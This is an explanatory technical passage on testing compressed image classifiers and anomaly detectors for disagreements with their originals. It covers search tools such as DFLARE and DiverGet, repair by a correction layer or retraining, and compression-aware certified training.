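Engineers can sort lost and gained detections by type only for inputs already collected, and a fixed test set may contain few inputs on which two models disagree. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, counted such inputs for three image classifiers that had the same accuracy before and after 8-bit quantization. The quantized networks and their originals gave different labels to 9, 5 and 62 of 10,000 test images.

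In differential testing, a program changes an input step by step until the original and compressed models disagree about it. Hooker and colleagues looked for existing photographs whose predicted labels changed after compression, whereas differential testing creates new images and can cover conditions missing from the test set.

### Why test sets contain few disagreements

A test set usually contains few disagreements, because it resembles the data that engineers used to tune the compression, and they would normally reject a compressed model that often disagreed with the original on that data. Disagreements also tend to lie near a decision boundary, where there are few test inputs. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared 536 images that caused disagreement for one CIFAR-10 network with 500 that did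 not. The network was at least 80% confident in its label for only 110 of the 536, compared with 462 of the 500.

Compressed models disagree with their originals much more often when conditions change. An 8-bit digit classifier disagreed with its original on 14 of 10,000 ordinary images and on 542 of 10,000 images with artificial fog. On the foggy images, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.78 percentage points.

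Some disagreements are far from any boundary. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues found 226 disagreements in which the probabilities of the two most likely labels were more than 95 percentage points apart. All of them came from 8-bit quantization in Google's TensorFlow Lite. They resemble the oil stain in the factory example, whose score fell by more than its wide margin.

### DFLARE step by step

DFLARE, a program by Tian and colleagues, uses only the two models' output probabilities. The software on phones and other small devices often returns nothing else, and a model with integer weights has no gradients to guide a search.

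DFLARE starts from an image that both models label the same. It picks one of six kinds of change, such as noise, blur or random new pixel values, and applies it to the best image so far. It then runs both models on the new image, which counts as one query. If their labels differ, the search succeeds and stops. Otherwise DFLARE scores the new image, keeps it if it scores at least as high as the best so far, and picks the next change. The search fails if it finds no disagreement within 180 seconds.

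With $p(x)$ and $p'(x)$ for the two models' confidence in their top label, the score is

$$H(x) = \frac{|p(x)-p'(x)|}{0.001} + O(x),$$

where $O(x)$ is 1 if the search has not yet seen a similar pair of outputs and 0 otherwise. An image with a confidence gap of 0.0500 and familiar outputs scores 50. An image with a gap of 0.0496 and new outputs scores 50.6, so DFLARE prefers it. The search therefore follows the larger gap, but when two gaps are almost equal it moves to outputs it hasn't explored.

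DFLARE also learns which changes work. It ranks them by how often each has raised the score, then proposes one at random and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(1-\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^{k'-k}\right),$$

where $k$ is the rank of the last change and $k'$ that of the proposed one. It always accepts a change with a better rank. It accepts one that ranks two places lower with a probability of 69%, and draws again if it rejects the proposal.

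### Success rates and search effort

Tian and colleagues tested 21 pairs of original and compressed classifiers, with 500 starting images for each. DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image, after an average of 25 queries and half a second. They compared it with DiffChaser, an earlier program that breeds a whole population of images in each round. DiffChaser needed an average of 3,643 queries and 52 seconds, and it often failed on the largest networks:

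| Compressed classifier | Accuracy before and after (%) | DFLARE: queries | DiffChaser: queries | DiffChaser: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (digits), 8 bits | 98.81 / 98.81 | 117 | 6,041 | 99.7% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10), pruned | 89.42 / 89.88 | 4.7 | 2,146 | 99.9% |
| ResNet-20, quantized | 89.42 / 88.89 | 10.2 | 1,511 | 74.1% |
| ResNet-20, distilled | 89.42 / 74.60 | 3.9 | 2,097 | 99.9% |
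| ResNeXt-101 (ImageNet), quantized | 96.45 / 96.33 | 34.5 | 2,030 | 12.0% |

DiffChaser favours images that one of the models classifies with low confidence. Two models can both have low confidence on an image and still give it the same label, so low confidence is a poor guide to disagreement.

Most of DFLARE's advantage comes from the term $O(x)$. Without it, the success rate fell to 83% on average and to 39% for the 8-bit LeNet-5 in the table. Both versions of that network are probably almost certain about most digits, so the gap stays near zero and can't guide the search. Choosing the changes at random made DFLARE only about 9% slower.

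Since DFLARE always finds a disagreement, only the effort it needs to find one may be informative. Tian and colleagues took an image classifier with thirteen convolutional layers and made thirteen copies, each with a different convolutional layer pruned. Every copy's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the original's. DFLARE needed much more time and many more queries when the last convolutional layer was pruned than when the first was. Like Biswas's sweep of first-layer sparsity, this is a sensitivity analysis, and it revealed differences between copies with nearly the same accuracy. But search effort measures only how easily some disagreement can be found, not which kinds of input are affected.

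### Realistic changes to the input

DFLARE keeps pixel values within their valid range but doesn't limit how much the search may change the starting image. A disagreement on an image that no camera would produce is of little use to an engineer. *DiverGet* (Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2022) therefore restricts the search to distortions that occur in practice.

DiverGet searches for image distortions that make the original and compressed models disagree. It varies the settings of these distortions, such as the angle of a rotation, instead of changing pixels directly, and favours settings that push the two models' output probabilities further apart. The tests used classifiers that identify land cover, such as crops or buildings, from aerial images with 103 or 204 wavelength bands. Two specialists in such images helped define the distortions, which include dead pixels, missing lines,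 stripes, lost bands, noise and rotation.

DiverGet also discards any image whose peak signal-to-noise ratio is below 20 decibels, the limit the specialists recommended. The ratio is $20\log_{10}(R/e)$, where $R$ is the highest possible pixel value and $e$ is the root-mean-square error that the distortion adds. The limit therefore allows a typical error of up to a tenth of $R$.

For one quantized network, the original test data contained no disagreements, while random distortions produced 133. The number of disagreements found this way depends on how many distorted images are generated. As a share of all generated images, disagreements made up 0.02% to 1.07% with random distortions and 3% to 24% with a guided search, depending on the network and dataset.

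Much of that improvement came from producing acceptable images more often. About 3 to 4% of the random distortions passed the check, compared with 68 to 76% of the guided ones. Dividing the rates of disagreement by these shares gives about 1.1 to 8 times as many disagreements per acceptable image for the guided search as for the random one.

Haj Yahmed and colleagues also adapted DiffChaser to these images. It found a disagreement from 11.25% of the starting images, while DiverGet found one from 40.98% with one search algorithm and 27.27% with another. DiffChaser only adds noise, so DiverGet's higher rates may be due as much to its richer distortions as to its search. DFLARE's 100% rate is not a reason to prefer it, because it was tested on other networks and did not check whether its inputs were realistic.

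The two studies of quantization had different results for quantization-aware training. Hu and colleagues found that it generally reduced disagreements, including on shifted data. In DiverGet's tests, it led to more disagreements than post-training quantization in three of four network-dataset combinations. Haj Yahmed and colleagues suggest that a method that sets its number ranges from the training data may do worse on distorted inputs.

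### Fooling a model and separating two models

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. It reveals a difference between the original and compressed models only if they respond to it differently. For example, a distortion might lead the compressed model, but not the original, to label a patch of asphalt as gravel. If both models label it as gravel, compression has not changed the answer.

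Tian and colleagues used two standard attacks to create 10,000 adversarial images against digit classifiers, but the original and compressed models labeled an average of only 18.6 of them differently. An engineer who tests a compressed detector only with attacks on the original would therefore miss most of the disagreements that a direct search can find. Published attacks also exploit differences between a model and its compressed copy, including targeted attacks that Haj Yahmed and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work.

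A disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong. Haj Yahmed and colleagues start only from images that the original model classifies correctly, and they assume that a mild distortion leaves the true label unchanged. Even then, the original model may be the one that misclassifies the distorted image.

### Searching for lost detections

These programs compared class labels or, in one of Tian and colleagues' tests, transcripts of speech. Their method should carry over to anomaly scores, but this adaptation is untested reasoning. With $f'(x)$ for the compressed detector's score, the search looks for a lost detection, an input with $f(x) \geq \tau$ and $f'(x) < \tau'$. It can start from known anomalies that both detectors catch. To choose between candidates, it can use the difference between their margins,

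$$g(x) = \big[f(x)-\tau\big] - \big[f'(x)-\tau'\big],$$

and drop any candidate that the original no longer flags. In the earlier factory example, this difference decided which detections were lost.

Take the same factory detector, with thresholds of 10 and 9, and start from the deep dent:

| Image | Original score | Compressed score | $g(x)$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dent as photographed | 14.0 | 12.8 | 0.2 | start |
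| With slight blur | 12.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | reject |
| In dimmer light | 13.1 | 10.9 | 1.2 | keep |
| Dimmer and rotated by 10° | 12.8 | 10.3 | 1.5 | keep |
| Dimmer still and rotated | 12.2 | 8.7 | 2.5 | lost detection |

Blur lowered both scores by similar amounts, so adding more of it would have led to a borderline image that either detector might miss. The original detector's score for the last image is still 2.2 above its threshold. An inspector must then confirm that the dent is visible, because the original could have raised a false alarm that the compressed detector avoided.

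Now suppose the engineer runs the search from 300 defects of three types and sorts the results. As a control, the engineer repeats it with a second original, trained from another seed, in place of the compressed detector:

| Type | Searches | Disagreements | Confirmed as defects | Confirmed in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dents | 100 | 70 | 62 | 20 |
| Scratches | 100 | 45 | 18 | 16 |
| Stains | 100 | 30 | 28 | 25 |

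Scratches gave more disagreements than stains, but in most of them the distortion had hidden the scratch. Only dents are well above the control. The search deliberately picks unfavourable conditions, so this result doesn't mean that the compressed detector misses 62% of dents. If most of the 62 images are dark, the engineer's next step is to photograph real dents in dim light and measure recall.

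The engineer should also photograph good parts in dim light. If the compressed detector's scores fall for those parts too, a separate threshold for dim conditions might let it catch the missed dents without changing the network.

### Repairing a model with the inputs found

Tian and colleagues used the disagreements from DFLARE to train a repair layer, which predicts the original model's label from the compressed model's output probabilities without changing either model. On average, the layer removed 32.73% of the disagreements but created new ones on 4.17% of the images on which the models had agreed. It did best on a pruned digit classifier, where it removed 48.48% of the disagreements and caused no new ones.

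Half of the images in this test were ones the search had found, on which the models disagreed, and half were the ordinary images it had started from. Disagreements are much rarer in normal use. For the quantized network that disagreed with its original on 62 of 10,000 test images, the layer fixed 15.04% of the disagreements and broke 0.52% of the ordinary images. At the same rates, it would fix about 9 images in the whole test set and break about 52. A layer trained on more ordinary images might do less harm.

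Hu and colleagues retrained the original network instead. They added the test images that had caused disagreements to the training data, trained for another five or ten passes, and quantized the result again. These are the numbers of test images on which at least one of the quantized versions disagreed with its original:

| Network | Before | After | Of these, old | Of these, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
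| LeNet-1 (digits) | 15 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| NiN (CIFAR-10) | 540 | 401 | 47 | 354 |
| DenseNet-121 (animals) | 3,834 | 3,324 | 2,230 | 1,094 |
| ResNet-50 (animals) | 469 | 462 | 24 | 438 |

For ResNet-50, retraining removed 445 of the 469 disagreements but added 438 new ones. The old ones were easy to remove because the network had trained on the images that caused them. Retraining also moves the decision boundaries closer to some other images, and rounding then changes those images' labels.

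The two results look different mainly because the teams changed and counted different things. Tian and colleagues left both models unchanged and tested the repair on more images from the same search. Hu and colleagues started with disagreements from an ordinary test set, produced a new original and a new quantized model, and checked the whole test set for new disagreements. When Tian and colleagues ran DFLARE again on six of their repaired models, it still found a disagreement from every starting image, but it needed about 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries.

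A repair layer of this kind would do little for an anomaly detector that outputs only a single score. If the compressed detector gives both a dent and a good part a score of 8.7, no correction based on the score alone can distinguish them. Retraining could separate them, but the engineer would then have to run the search again and check every type of anomaly, not only dents.

### When a search finds nothing

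A search may miss disagreements because the search program is weak or the time limit is too short, and an engineer could then wrongly conclude that the two models nearly always agree. DiffChaser failed on 79 to 88% of the ImageNet starting images, while DFLARE succeeded on every starting image with the same networks. For one quantized CIFAR-10 network, DFLARE's success rate was 76.93% with a limit of 15 seconds, 43.76% with 10 seconds and 10.90% with 5 seconds.

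Random sampling can put an upper limit on how often the two models disagree. If $n$ independent samples contain no disagreement, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 3,000 such samples give a limit of 0.1%. But the lowest rate that DiverGet's random distortions produced was 0.02%, and at that rate 3,000 samples would contain no disagreement 55% of the time. The limit also applies only to the kinds of distortion sampled. A guided search gives no such limit, because it doesn't draw its inputs independently.

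The engineer could test the search by deleting the weights that respond to stains in a copy of the detector, then checking whether the search finds stains that the copy misses. If it doesn't, then finding nothing in the real compressed detector is only weak evidence that it agrees with the original. Even a search that passes this test explores only inputs similar to the ones it starts from, so it is unlikely to find a blind spot for oil stains unless someone supplies an oil stain or a distortion that resembles one.

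### Certificates for compressed models

A certificate replaces the search with a proof. It guarantees that the model gives the correct label to every input $x'$ that differs from a labeled input $x$ by at most the radius $\varepsilon$ in each value.

Suppose a detector computes the score $3a-2b$ and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 9. An anomaly with $a=5$ and $b=2$ scores 11. If each value can change by up to 0.2, the lowest possible score is $3(4.8)-2(2.2)=10$, so the alarm is certified against any such change. Now suppose compression reduces the weight on $a$ from 3 to 2.75 and leaves the threshold at 9. The anomaly scores 9.75 and the detector still catches it, but the lowest possible score is 8.8, so the certificate no longer holds. A model can therefore lose many of its certificates while its accuracy drops much less.

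In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) train networks to keep their robustness certificates after compression. At each training step, their method, CACTUS, adds the loss of the full network to that of a compressed version. For pruning, CACTUS makes the compressed version by removing a random share of the weights. Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantization CACTUS looks for the most harmful change to the weights within a fixed limit. If the limit is at least half a quantization step, the worst change is at least as harmful as rounding, but CACTUS finds that change only approximately.

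They tested image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8 out of 255 brightness levels, the results were as follows. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with a certificate:

| Training method | Accuracy, full precision | Certified accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, 8 bits | Certified accuracy, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, which ignores compression | 52.38% | 35.13% | 42.18% | 1.12% |
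| QA-IBP, designed for quantized networks | 36.78% | 22.53% | 32.57% | 20.75% |
| CACTUS | 51.27% | 32.65% | 49.38% | 28.81% |

The drop to 1.12% may be larger than quantization usually causes. In the same experiment, storing the SABR network in 16 bits lowered its accuracy by 7 points and its certified accuracy to 12.11%. Hooker and colleagues' networks lost only 0.03 points of accuracy at 16 bits, so the way Xu and Singh quantized may have been unusually damaging.

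The advantage of CACTUS over SABR depended on the pruning method. When Xu and Singh removed 70% of the weights in each layer, certified accuracy was 32.46% with CACTUS and 31.73% with SABR, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. When they removed whole filters instead, it was 30.41% with CACTUS and 22.38% with SABR. CACTUS took 23% longer to train than SABR for quantization and 41% longer for pruning.

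A certificate applies to one network, so the engineer has to verify the compressed model separately. If the original and compressed models both have a certificate for the same input and radius, they agree on every input within that radius. For a detector of known attacks, a certificate could guarantee that small changes to one recorded attack won't hide it. It wouldn't cover fog, a large rotation or a different kind of attack, which all lie far outside the radius. An unrecorded anomaly has no certificate, because there is no labelled example to verify.
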